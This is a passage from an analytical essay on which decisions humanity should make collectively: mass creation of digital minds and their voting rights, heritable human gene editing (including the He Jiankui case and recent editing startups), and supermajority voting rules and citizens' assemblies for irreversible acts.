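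The dispute matters for reserved decisions because the two sides would disagree about whether switching off a billion copies of a model undoes the decision to create them. *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* points out that either mistake is serious, since people could harm beings that matter or sacrifice humans and animals for machines that don't. Each company now makes this judgement for itself, and its conclusion affects how it treats its models and what those models tell the public about themselves.

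### Where the threshold lies

Creating ten billion digital minds is a species-wide decision, though creating one is not. If humanity reserves only the larger decision for itself, it has to specify how many minds require a collective decision and set that threshold early enough to be able to act.

To finish deciding before digital minds outnumber people, humanity would have to start while there are at most 8 billion / gᵗ minds, where g is the factor by which their number multiplies each year and t is the number of years the decision takes. In Caviola and Saad's median forecast, the minds' total welfare capacity grows a thousandfold in the second year. If the number of minds grew at that rate and a decision took two years, it would have to start before there were more than 8,000 minds. Between the fifth and tenth years, the forecast growth slows to about fourfold a year, which would raise that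 limit to about 500 million.

Inspectors could easily find 500 million minds, because on H100 chips they would draw 350 gigawatts. A group of 8,000 would draw only 5.6 megawatts and could run unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. So when growth is fast enough to be dangerous, the threshold falls to a number of minds that nobody could detect from outside the data centre. At that speed, a rule has to apply before copying starts. Humanity could reserve the decision to release any mind that controls its own copying and can pay for the hardware. A licence could also let a company run a fixed number of minds, with humanity deciding on any increase.

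Counting minds may also be the wrong approach. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two possibilities: that one digital mind could outweigh a human, and that many ordinary ones could do so collectively. The distinction matters for setting a threshold because, if welfare rises faster than the cost of building a larger mind, a single giant system could have more at stake than all of humanity, and a limit on numbers would miss it. Such a limit would also miss a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person and so has a thousand years of experience in one year. A ceiling on computing power would cover both cases, though it would also restrict a lot of harmless software. Perhaps the best option for now is to set a low ceiling for systems that a substantial share of experts think might be conscious, and raise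 it as they learn more.

### Who votes on the minds that already exist

Whoever first creates digital minds may also create the electorate that judges the decision to create them. If eight billion humans and every digital mind had one vote each, a digital population that started with one mind would have a majority after 33 doublings. Requiring two thirds of the vote would delay digital minds' control of the outcome by one doubling. Requiring nine tenths would delay it by four, or two years if the population doubled every six months.

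Jonas warned that people can shape their successors' wishes, and a company can do the same to the minds it designs. Bostrom and Shulman recommend designing minds that are likely to approve of having been created. This is kind to the minds, but it makes their votes useless as a test of whether to create them. Bostrom and Shulman recognise part of the danger, since they would forbid creating miserable minds even if those minds approved. They also conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

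The simplest response is to give digital minds no vote. This removes any political reason to create them and keeps humans in control. But if the minds matter as much as people do, the rule also creates a permanent underclass with no peaceful way to object to being deleted. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would resemble doctrines of racial supremacy. They think differences between minds can justify different treatment, but this defence would not cover a faithful simulation of a human brain.

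Making new digital minds wait to vote would treat them rather like children. It would give people time to learn whether the minds had interests and thought for themselves. Bostrom and Shulman's closest proposal is to delay compensation. They suggest that society might restrict early AI systems for safety and compensate them once the danger had passed. An eighteen-year wait for the vote would not stop a patient creator, because digital minds do not age and a population that doubled every six months would double 36 times in that period. For a mind running a thousand times faster than a human, the wait would feel like 18,000 years. The delay could also give a company a reason to delete its minds just before they qualified.

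Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates themselves might have to share their one vote with the copies, so that they would gain no voting power by making more. If a person made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote. They ask whether people would accept this rule for humans who could clone themselves at will, and it seems likely that they would. The rule works less well for minds that a company builds from scratch, because a company has no vote to share.

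The cap could apply to those minds as a group. Suppose digital minds together hold 20 per cent of the vote, however many there are. Under simple majority rule, if they all voted the same way, they could pass a proposal that 62 per cent of humans opposed. If proposals needed a two-thirds majority, they would need support from at least 58 per cent of humans, but could block any proposal with support from only 17 per cent. A group cap also lets one creator dominate the digital minds' share of the vote by making the most copies, so each creator's minds would need their own limit.

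*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that this whole approach applies the language of human rights to beings it may not fit. Voting, for example, assumes that voters can be counted, and it is unclear whether a thousand identical copies are a thousand people or one. That uncertainty is another reason to prefer a cap, which gives the same total either way.

None of these rules settles who should approve the first mass creation. Only those who already exist can vote on it, perhaps with trustees to represent the future minds. Once created, the minds could reasonably have a limited say in how others treat them, but people should be much more reluctant to let them vote on making more of their own kind. Otherwise a company could create a billion minds and use their votes to authorise a billion more. Bostrom and Shulman would limit the political power of illegally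 made copies, which is sensible but doesn't cover copies a company makes before any law forbids it.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a good use of the same power, in which people create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans' rights and would design their successors to want the same. They argue this may be permissible, partly because programmers have to give a machine some preferences and might as well choose good ones. Such a majority could protect humans better than any cap on the number of digital minds. But a company acting alone could use the same method to build a majority loyal to itself, so the case for reserving mass creation for humanity as a whole applies to the minds' values as well as their number.

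## Altering human nature

Whoever designs a digital mind chooses its traits, and people who edit embryos would have a more limited form of that power over humans. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) contains the strongest proposal to deny them that power, a draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with deliberately edited embryos, eggs or sperm, and they could not join with reservations. The preamble denies that any "individual, nation or corporation" has the right to carry out such procedures.

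Annas and colleagues argue that changing a fundamental human characteristic concerns everyone, so the decision should belong to "a body that is representative of everyone on the planet". They name the United Nations as the only existing candidate. But their draft bans editing and sets up a conference of member states to oversee the ban, with no vote on whether to allow editing. It would therefore take the decision away from companies and nations without giving humanity a way to make it. They defend the ban because it shifts the burden of proof to supporters of editing, who would have to persuade people to change the law before going ahead.

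Governments failed to agree on a treaty even against cloning, which should have been the easier half of the proposal because governments around the world had condemned it. France and Germany proposed a treaty, but in November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Another 15 countries abstained and 17 were absent. Almost no government wanted to allow cloned babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

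The philosopher Françoise Baylis makes a gentler claim. In Rorotoko's *Altered Inheritance* (2020), an account of her book of that name, she writes that "the human genome belongs to all of us" and that everyone should have a say in how people edit it. She means the ownership metaphorically. If everyone literally owned the genome, parents would need the world's permission to pass on even unedited genes. She argues that everyone has an interest in the genome, so people should ask how editing could serve the common good before they ask who has a right to do it. This is a good reason for public debate but a weaker reason to let everyone overrule one couple, because people also have an interest in how their neighbours raise children and mostly have no right to decide it.

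Jürgen Habermas is concerned with the relationship between the person who designs and the person designed more than with the gene pool. *The Future of Human Nature*, first published in German in 2001, argues that people can see themselves as authoring their own lives partly because nobody chose their natural starting point. A child whose parents picked her talents has to share that authorship with them. She can question her upbringing and reject it as a teenager, but she cannot reject the genes they chose in the same way. Habermas thinks this creates a lasting inequality that a society of equals cannot accept. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents may reasonably presume that the child would agree.

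His argument seems too strong for most traits. A girl with an edited gene for musical talent is as free to give up the violin as a girl who got the same gene by chance. The argument is more convincing when the edit affects what she wants, since she would then use altered desires to judge what her parents did. Either way, he describes a wrong to a particular child, which a national law on reproduction could address. Such a wrong doesn't by itself make the decision one for the whole species.

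### The rules so far

The closest thing to a worldwide rule is UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997). Article 1 calls the genome the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense", and Article 3 adds that it "by its nature evolves". Article 11 rules out cloning people. The declaration is less definite about heritable editing. Under Article 24, UNESCO's bioethics committee is to identify practices that could be contrary to human dignity, such as "germ-line interventions".

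The only binding international rule is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty. It lets doctors modify a patient's genome to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, provided they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. A cancer treatment that damages a patient's sperm as a side effect is therefore still legal. According to the Council of Europe's *Genome editing technologies*, the Council's bioethics committee reviewed the article in 2021, decided that the conditions for changing it were not met, and issued clarifications the following year.

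Thirty countries have ratified the convention, but the United States and China have not. National bans are more common. Schennach (2023), in *Heritable genome editing in human beings*, a report for the Council's parliamentary assembly, cites a survey of 96 countries with relevant policies. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with edited embryos or reproductive cells, and none explicitly permitted it. Schennach wants to keep the ban even if the technique becomes safe.

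Scientists set a different condition at an international summit in 2015. The organisers' statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until it was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Baylis helped to write it, as did Paul Berg, who had led the pause before Asilomar. The organisers noted that edits would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay within one country, but they accepted that each nation has final authority over what happens on its own territory. They therefore treated the genome as a shared concern but left the decision to national governments, which could each reach a different answer.

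### He Jiankui and the companies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He tried to make the girls resistant to it by disabling CCR5, a gene that helps the virus enter cells. The scientific commentary *Gene-edited babies* reports that both copies of the gene had changed in Nana. Lulu had one normal copy and one missing 15 DNA letters, so she probably gained little or no protection. A third edited child was born in 2019.

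That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, he was convicted of illegal medical practice, and the court found that neither he nor his two co-defendants had a doctor's licence. A licensed doctor might have been harder to convict, but China closed that gap in 2021 by making it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

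For several years nobody publicly tried to repeat the experiment. Then, in May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide ban on heritable editing. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), one of their leaders says it will be at least that long before anyone has the tools to make it safe. They also want to cut off funding, equipment and academic rewards for anyone who defies the ban. Their members develop treatments that embryo editing could one day compete with, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise.

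Within three months, the biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company to edit embryos. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". Two other companies, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio, had similar ambitions. The three organisations repeated their call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to normalise the practice.

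According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), Congress has for about a decade added some hundred words to its annual spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. If Congress left those words out one year, companies could apply to run trials in the United States. They could also go abroad. Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates, and the biologist Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, suggested that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos in a foreign country within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations think the safety research alone would take much more than a decade. If both estimates are right, a company could produce edited babies many years before anyone understood the risks.

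Tie's first company closed in March 2026, and she started another, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and only on severe inherited diseases. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, reports that she hopes to get around the federal ban with state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments (*Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

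Embryo editing is improving. Base editing changes single DNA letters without cutting through both strands, and researchers reported in June 2026 that they had used it in human embryos. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) says base editing may make engineered embryos possible. According to the headline of a news report that ISCT listed in June, it fixed some mutations but created others. Another obstacle is mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells end up with different edits. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may look perfect even when others contain errors. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that the practice was still illegal in the United States at the end of September, and that Origin Genomics was trying to show that the benefits would outweigh the risks.

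### What one edited child changes

The draft convention treats every edited pregnancy as a species-altering act, but an edit to one of a girl's two copies of a gene will probably die out if it gives no advantage. If she and her descendants have two children each on average, with random variation, there is about an 84 per cent chance that nobody will carry it ten generations later.

The gene pool is also changing naturally. Each baby has roughly 70 single-letter mutations that neither parent had. With about 130 million births a year, that makes some nine billion new mutations. A genome of three billion letters has about nine billion possible single-letter changes, so on average each one arises somewhere in the world about once a year. The convention would forbid even an edit that replaces a disease-causing letter with the one most people have, which adds nothing new to the gene pool.

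These numbers do not show that editing is harmless. Natural mutations are scattered at random, whereas parents might all choose the same few edits. But a ban on the first edit needs some other justification, such as the danger to the child.

Very few parents have the strongest medical case for editing embryos. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can test several embryos and implant a healthy one, unless every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites an analysis of 19 genetic disorders that found fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. In India, perhaps 200 couples would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia. Sickle cell disease in sub-Saharan Africa might account for thousands more.

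For these couples the decision looks personal. Annas and colleagues deny that there is a right to a genetically related child. They point out that if a man's identical twin fathered a child with the man's wife, the child would be as closely related to the husband as his own, yet hardly anyone would say this satisfied his right to reproduce. The example shows that people want more than a genetic link, but it does not rule out a claim by a couple who want to raise a healthy child of their own against a government that stops them. Under subsidiarity, a medical regulator should hear that claim and can weigh it against the risk to the child.

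At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, Berry instead argued from the small numbers that heritable editing had little medical benefit and that its real use was enhancement, above all to have cleverer children. One of the organisers, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, hopes that a more intelligent generation could help prevent AI from destroying the world. Babies edited in 2028 would turn 20 in 2048, so his plan would work only if AI developed much more slowly than it has recently.

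Enhancement by one family also puts pressure on others. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that he expects many parents to edit reluctantly. He gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and might feel obliged to lighten a future child's skin despite finding the idea abhorrent. Each choice would be understandable, but together they would make life harder for the children whose parents refused. Governments often deal with this kind of pressure, for instance by banning drugs in sport, so it justifies regulation. It becomes a matter for humanity as a whole only if clinics in one country can undo every other country's rules, or if the trait starts to change people everywhere.

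### Consensus as a moral test

Critics of He Jiankui often accused him of defying an international consensus. Baylis asked in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human Genome Editing* which consensus they meant, since the 2015 summit had demanded one as a condition for going ahead but had not reached one. After the gene-edited babies were born, scientific academies set up a commission to work out how embryo editing could move into clinics. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* objects that this handed a small committee "a question that belongs to all of humanity", which is whether anyone should do it at all.

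It is hard to tell when a consensus exists. Berry and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and an investor in Preventive, have both cited Pew Research Center polling. Berry showed results from a 2020 survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, so supporters and opponents could each claim public support. Sam Riedijk, who runs public discussions of the subject in the Netherlands, told Undark that the wording of a question can sway the answers. Her group's review of ten years of such studies found that participants were mostly white and highly educated.

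The bioethicist Eric Juengst has a more basic objection to using public consensus as a moral test, which he calls crowdsourcing the moral limits of gene editing. Even a perfect survey would measure only what people accept, and people can agree on something unjust. In 1958 only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people. Requiring such couples to wait for broad societal consensus before having children would have been deeply unjust, even though their children changed the gene pool, as gene-edited children would.

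This is a strong objection to letting the public decide what one couple may do. It is weaker when an act would change everyone's circumstances, because whichever side lost the vote would have to live with the result. Some procedure has to settle the matter, and a public one is more legitimate than a decision by a company's board. But requiring consensus favours the status quo, since a minority can block a change, while leaving things as they are requires no consensus.

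Bostrom and Ord examined the preference for the status quo in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord suspect that a similar bias lies behind much opposition to enhancement. They ask people who think raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Hardly anyone thinks so. The objector then has to explain why the present level, which evolution produced without selecting for happiness, should be the best.

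Some traits, such as body temperature, pass this test easily, because people die if they move far in either direction. For intelligence, an objector might say that any change would be disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord answer with a second thought experiment. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody intervenes. If nobody would want to intervene, it's hard to maintain that the higher level is bad in itself.

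The reversal test is effective against the idea that present human nature deserves protection simply because it is human nature, but it does not answer an objection about authority. Someone who objects to a company raising the whole world's intelligence without asking can object to a company lowering it for the same reason, without believing that the present level is best. The case for reserving the decision for humanity as a whole can therefore survive the reversal test if it rests on who is affected and how permanently, both of which depend on the kind of change.

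### Traits that spread through whole populations

A gene edit changes the species if enough parents choose it. In 2023, 2.6 per cent of American babies came from in vitro fertilisation. Suppose the same share of the world's babies had both copies of a gene edited in every generation, and the edit did not affect how many children people had. After n generations, the edited version would make up 1 − 0.974ⁿ of all copies of the gene. It would reach half after about 26 generations, or 700 years. If half of all babies were edited in each generation, it would reach half in one generation and 94 per cent in four.

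Heritable editing gives humanity far more warning than a self-replicating probe does, unless a government makes an edit compulsory or nearly every parent wants it. An edit is also more reversible, because later parents could use the same technique to restore the original DNA in their own children if people keep a record of it.

The main danger of a widespread genetic edit is that it could give nearly everyone the same weakness. People with no working copy of the CCR5 gene resist HIV but seem more likely to fall seriously ill from West Nile virus. That is a problem for a few patients now, but it could be a catastrophe if nearly everyone lacked a working copy and a worse virus exploited the same weakness. To guard against this, nations could permit an edit until, say, one per cent of the world's newborns had it, and require a collective decision to go further. Inspectors could check compliance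 at fertility clinics.

### Division into separate groups

Apart from the safety of children, Annas and colleagues' main argument is that successful enhancement would split the species. They take the scenario from the biologist Lee Silver, who expected parents to buy genetic advantages as they now buy early education, until the enhanced "GenRich" and the unenhanced "naturals" became separate species. Annas and colleagues predict that the enhanced would see everyone else as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that the unenhanced might attack first. They therefore call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

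They present the violence as predictable, which overstates what anyone can know. Silver's scenario also needs more than a few improved genes, because people with different versions of a gene can have children together. A reproductive barrier might arise if designers put their improvements on an extra pair of chromosomes. Someone with 48 chromosomes and a partner with 46 would have children with 47, who might have trouble having children themselves. Parents could accept this for the benefits, and their descendants would then inherit the barrier.

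But groups don't need to be separate species for one to enslave another, since slaveholders often had children with the people they owned. The more realistic danger is that a hereditary class with real and visible advantages will stop accepting others as equals. Annas and colleagues dismiss the hope of equal access because, by their count, fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to modern medical care.

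Dividing humanity into groups with very different mental abilities is a good candidate for a reserved matter because it would damage humanity's ability to decide anything together afterwards. One person, one vote is easier to defend among people of broadly similar abilities. If one group could outthink the other as easily as adults outthink small children, its members might sincerely conclude that the others should not vote. Humanity would also have to decide early, because once the two groups existed, nobody could merge them again without telling people whom to have children with.

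A ban has a similar risk on a smaller scale. Some parents will break it, and their children may grow up being seen as evidence of a crime. The draft convention would punish those who start the pregnancy, and any version of it should also guarantee the resulting child the same rights as everyone else.

### Changing the people who will judge

Later generations can reverse an edit they regret, but an edit could leave them unable to regret it. Suppose a government alters every newborn to be contented and obedient. Eighty years later it holds a referendum on the change, and 99 per cent approve. The result is worthless as evidence, because people altered in this way would approve whether the change was good or bad.

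Jonas warned that people can shape their successors' wishes. Changing successors' values removes the main reason for waiting and learning, because the people who would have to learn from a mistake can no longer recognise it. A change to values is therefore irreversible in a way that a change to height is not, even if undoing it would be technically simple.

No known genetic edit could change human values, because many genes each have a slight influence on temperament, and upbringing matters too. But some philosophers think humanity should try to find a way. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people evolved to care about small groups and the near future, and that this could be fatal now that a few people can kill millions. They favour research into biomedical ways of making people more altruistic and fair. If they are right about the danger, refusing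 to change human values also risks everyone's lives.

Parents and schools already shape children's values, and people don't generally think humanity as a whole should decide what they teach. Education is tolerable because it works imperfectly. Children hear other opinions, compare them with what they were taught, and often rebel. A technique that instilled values every time would remove that check. It would also attract the people who should least have it, such as rulers who want to make the next generation loyal without persuading it.

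The reversal test helps little with values. People judge a change by the values they already have, so a change in almost any direction looks like a loss, and after the change the new values would look best for the same reason. Neither the people before the change nor the people after it are impartial. A temporary change would provide better evidence. Volunteers could take a drug that made them more altruistic for a month and, after it wore off, say whether they had acted better and whether they wanted to return to that state. Their answers would still be open to dispute, but they would have experienced both states. People who inherited the change could not make that comparison.

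## Voting rules and institutions for a decision by humanity

Suppose everyone on Earth votes each year on whether to launch a self-replicating probe that cannot be recalled. A simple majority decides, and a rejected launch can be voted on again the next year. Support averages 45 per cent, but events shift it independently each year, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The launch has a 16 per cent chance of being approved in any one year, and an 82 per cent chance of being approved at least once in ten years.

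In this example, the launch goes ahead even if nobody misjudges the probe, because its supporters need to win in only one year. Requiring 60 per cent support would cut the chance of a launch within ten years to about 1 per cent. If support averaged 55 per cent instead, the chance under the same rule would be 82 per cent. A higher threshold therefore does much more to stop an unpopular launch than a popular one, which it mostly delays.

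### How large a majority

In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) calculate how large a majority should be required for an irreversible decision. Their example is the 2016 British referendum, in which a simple majority was enough to leave the European Union. They treat leaving as irreversible, whereas a vote to stay would have allowed another vote later.

In their model, a share p of people would gain from the act in a given period and the rest would lose. Everyone gets ½ per period until society acts, after which those who gain get 1 and those who lose get 0. The share p changes at random from one period to the next, both before and after the act. The next period counts δ times as much as the current one, where δ is between 0 and 1.

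If people could undo the act, society should do whatever benefits most people at the time. If they can't, waiting has extra value. Let S be the value of starting a period without having acted, and A the value of starting one after acting. Acting now is worth p + δA, and waiting is worth ½ + δS. So acting is better only if p is at least ½ + D, where D = δ(S − A) is the option value of waiting.

To find D, compare two societies at the start of a period. The one that has already acted gets p + δA. The other can get the same by acting, or it can wait, which is better by D + ½ − p whenever that number is positive. On average, its freedom to choose is therefore worth E[max(0, D + ½ − p)], where E stands for the average over all the values p might take. This advantage comes one period later, so its present value is

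D = δE[max(0, D + ½ − p)].

D is always positive, so the threshold c = ½ + D is above one half. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average of max(0, c − p) is c²/2. This gives δc² − 2c + 1 = 0, so c = (1 − √(1 − δ))/δ.

| Weight on the next period (δ) | Share who must gain | Average number of votes until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 76% | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 11 |
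| 0.999 | 97% | 33 |

These thresholds depend on how quickly people's circumstances change. If next year counts 99 per cent as much as this year and p changes every year, the act needs 91 per cent. If p changes only once a decade, the weight falls to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9, and the act needs only 76 per cent.

Sometimes no majority is large enough to justify acting. If the average share of people who gain, m, is below one half, society should never act once δ reaches 1/(2(1 − m)). For an average of 45 per cent, this threshold is about 0.91. At or above that value, society should refuse even in a year when everybody would gain, because most people would lose in most of the years that followed.

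### Voting for an outcome nobody wants

A low threshold can also lead people to approve an act that they would all prefer never to happen. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, δ is 0.9 and on average 43 per cent of people gain in each period. Even someone who gains today would prefer society never to act, because acting would give her 0.5 more now but she would expect to lose 0.64 in later periods.

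Her vote depends on how she expects other people to vote. Suppose she thinks they will always vote for whatever benefits them at the time. Under simple majority rule, the act then has a 40 per cent chance of passing in each later period. A No today would probably protect her for only a few periods, which is worth 0.31 to her, so she takes the 0.5 and votes Yes. Everyone else who gains today reasons the same way, so her expectation is correct. By the model's formulas, only a threshold above about 79 per cent rules out this outcome in the example.

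Moldovanu and Rosar also find that setting the threshold too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. As δ approaches 1, the loss from too low a threshold can grow without limit. For an act that benefits most people on average, the loss from too high a threshold ends up smaller than what one person gains in a single good period. When the threshold is very high, even some people who lose today vote Yes, because they expect to benefit later and don't want to wait too long.

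Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, recommend a lower threshold. Their model has only two periods, which count equally, so there is less of a future to protect. In each period, every voter pays a cost c for the project and has an even chance of receiving a benefit of 1. The cost is the same in both periods and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Voters know whether they would benefit in the first period but not in the second. They can approve the project at once or wait and vote again.

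The best threshold in this model is between 7/11, or 63.6 per cent, and two thirds. A simple majority would be best if people had to decide once and for all in the first period, but when they can wait it is the worst rule, worse even than unanimity. If people might be able to undo the project, the best threshold stays between 63.6 and 75 per cent as long as the chance of that is no more than one half.

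Messner and Polborn show that the option to wait can make a society worse off, though it never does so for a single decision-maker. Suppose a project costs 0.8 in each period. Someone who benefits today gains 0.2 now but can expect to lose 0.3 next period, so she would reject the project if today's vote were final, to avoid an overall loss of 0.1. But if a large electorate can vote again by simple majority, a project rejected today has about an even chance of passing next period, which gives her an expected loss of 0.15. She therefore votes Yes today because the expected loss is smaller. If the project then passes narrowly, it leaves people 0.6 worse off on average.

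With more than five voters, the option to wait does some harm even under the best supermajority rule. The harm under that rule shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, so it would matter more in an assembly of states than in a global referendum.

### Making both answers harder to reach

Another remedy is to let a No become final as well. Before the 2016 referendum Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave, said that losing by 52 to 48 would be "unfinished business" but that losing by two to one would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this into a voting rule. For example, the probe is launched if 60 per cent vote for it, all launches are banned forever if 60 per cent vote against, and any result in between leads to another vote.

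This rule removes the bad outcome in which people approve an act because they expect others to approve it soon anyway. In a year when most people would lose from a launch, the No side can end the matter permanently, so voting No might bring lasting safety rather than a short delay. If the future matters enough, even people who would gain from a launch today vote No. In the example above, the model implies this whenever δ is above 0.92, whatever margin the rule requires. But if a launch would sometimes be right, people still have to choose the threshold carefully.

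A permanent No also gives up the chance to act after learning more. It may not be possible, since no generation can easily stop the next from reopening the question. A more realistic version might close the question for 30 years if the vote goes against the launch by a wide margin.

It may be simpler to make approval harder by requiring people to vote Yes more than once. Sweden's parliament can similarly amend the constitution by passing the same text twice with an election in between. If a launch in the example of yearly referendums needed a simple majority three years running, average support of 45 per cent would give it less than a 3 per cent chance of passing within ten years. Average support of 55 per cent would give it a 98 per cent chance, compared with 82 per cent under the 60 per cent rule. Real opinion changes more slowly than in the example, so the votes would have to be several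 years apart, but the rule would give people a chance to reconsider a Yes before the launch.

### Why not require everyone to agree?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a trade-off in choosing how large a majority to require. A simple majority can pass projects that do more harm than good, because the losing minority bears part of the burden. Raising the threshold reduces this danger, and under unanimity nothing passes that makes any voter worse off. But agreement takes more effort as the required share rises, so they looked for the rule that minimized the sum of this effort and the harm to outvoted people.

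Unanimity also blocks projects that would do much more good than harm. Messner and Polborn cite a 1998 paper in which Joel Guttman counts both kinds of mistake, approving bad projects and rejecting good ones. When gains and losses are symmetric and people decide only once, simple majority rule gives the smallest total. Irreversibility is a reason to require more than a simple majority, but not unanimity.

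Under unanimity, the winners could in principle pay the losers to agree, but each voter can hold out for more than their loss. If an agreement would bring 193 countries a total of $193 billion, any one of them could refuse to sign until the others gave it most of the money. Payment also cannot compensate people who would die. And because a single voter can block any change, unanimity protects the status quo even when it threatens everyone.

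### What the models leave out

In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, each winner gains exactly as much as each loser loses. In Messner and Polborn's, the two amounts differ from project to project but balance out on average. Suppose instead that each winner gains g and each loser loses a much larger amount, l. Even in a single vote with no option value, the act then does more good than harm only if the share of people who gain exceeds l/(g + l). If three people would gain 1 unit each from a launch and two would lose 10 each, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 per cent, but only 60 per cent gain. An act that might kill some of the voters could easily require a threshold that high.

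Both models also leave out future people, which is an even larger omission. The electorate stays the same, so δ measures how much voters care about their own later lives. A society that cared about its descendants as much as itself, and discounted the future only for a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, would set δ at 0.999. With p uniform, it would then require a 97 per cent majority. Even that rule would count only the interests of people now alive, so an act that benefited nearly all of them and harmed nearly everyone born later could pass easily.

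The argument for a supermajority in these models also depends on people's interests changing. If the same people always gained and the same people always lost, a simple majority would be the best rule in both models. Someone who expects a launch to have such fixed winners and losers would need a different argument for a supermajority, such as unequal stakes or the interests of future people. Moldovanu and Rosar also leave out learning about the act itself, which is the main reason for waiting in the economists' original argument.

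The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. A two-thirds majority in two votes several years apart seems a reasonable minimum for most irreversible acts, with a higher threshold for any that might kill people. An emergency vote on deflecting an asteroid should require less, because a No would be irreversible too.

### Ways of asking humanity

The easiest way to collect humanity's answer is a vote of governments, since the United Nations already holds such votes. But two thirds of its 193 members can represent less than a tenth of the world's people, while India and China together have more than a third of the people and only two votes. A launch could instead require approval from two thirds of governments, representing two thirds of the world's population. This would prevent a minority of either governments or people from approving it, but would not help people whose governments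 ignore them.

A global referendum would ask people directly. India's 2024 election, the largest ever held, had almost a billion registered voters and took six weeks. A vote of all the world's adults would be about six times as large, and many voters would live under governments that don't allow free campaigning. A referendum would also be an expensive way to measure opinion, because a random sample of 10,000 people could estimate support to within about one percentage point. Its advantage is that everyone could take part, which matters if the purpose is consent. But with billions of other people voting, nobody would have much reason to study the question closely.

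Citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, address that problem. In France, 150 citizens spent nine months considering how to cut carbon emissions by at least 40 per cent within a decade, and heard from more than 100 experts. A thousand people studying a launch for 200 hours each would spend 200,000 hours in total, whereas all the world's adults would spend over a trillion.

A small assembly can give the wrong answer by chance. If 60 per cent of humanity would support a launch after studying it, a random assembly of 150 would still reach a two-thirds vote in favour about one time in 18. An assembly of a thousand would almost never do so, and three assemblies of 150 would all do so only about once in 6,000 times. But drawing more people would not correct for a biased briefing given to every assembly. Most countries would have nobody in an assembly of 150, so their citizens might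 reasonably ask why its decision should bind them.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, has held a citizens' assembly on synthetic biology. It planned to draw at least 16 member institutions at random, balanced by region, to hear from a "silent majority" who had not taken part in its disputes over the subject (IUCN, 2023). IUCN's *Listening to the silent majority* calls this one of the first uses of a citizens' assembly at the global level. The assembly made 80 recommendations, which fed into a policy that the members later adopted. However, it represented organisations that had already chosen to join a conservation body rather than the general public.

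AI systems might instead infer what people would want if they thought carefully. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, define the will of humanity as every person's deliberate preferences across all possible futures. They represent it as a table with a row for each person. The table would be too large to fill in by asking people, so an AI would have to infer most of the entries from what people had said about other things.

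Even a complete table would not settle whether to launch. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose how to combine the rows into one decision. They don't say which method is right, so the choice between a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and a weighted vote remains open.

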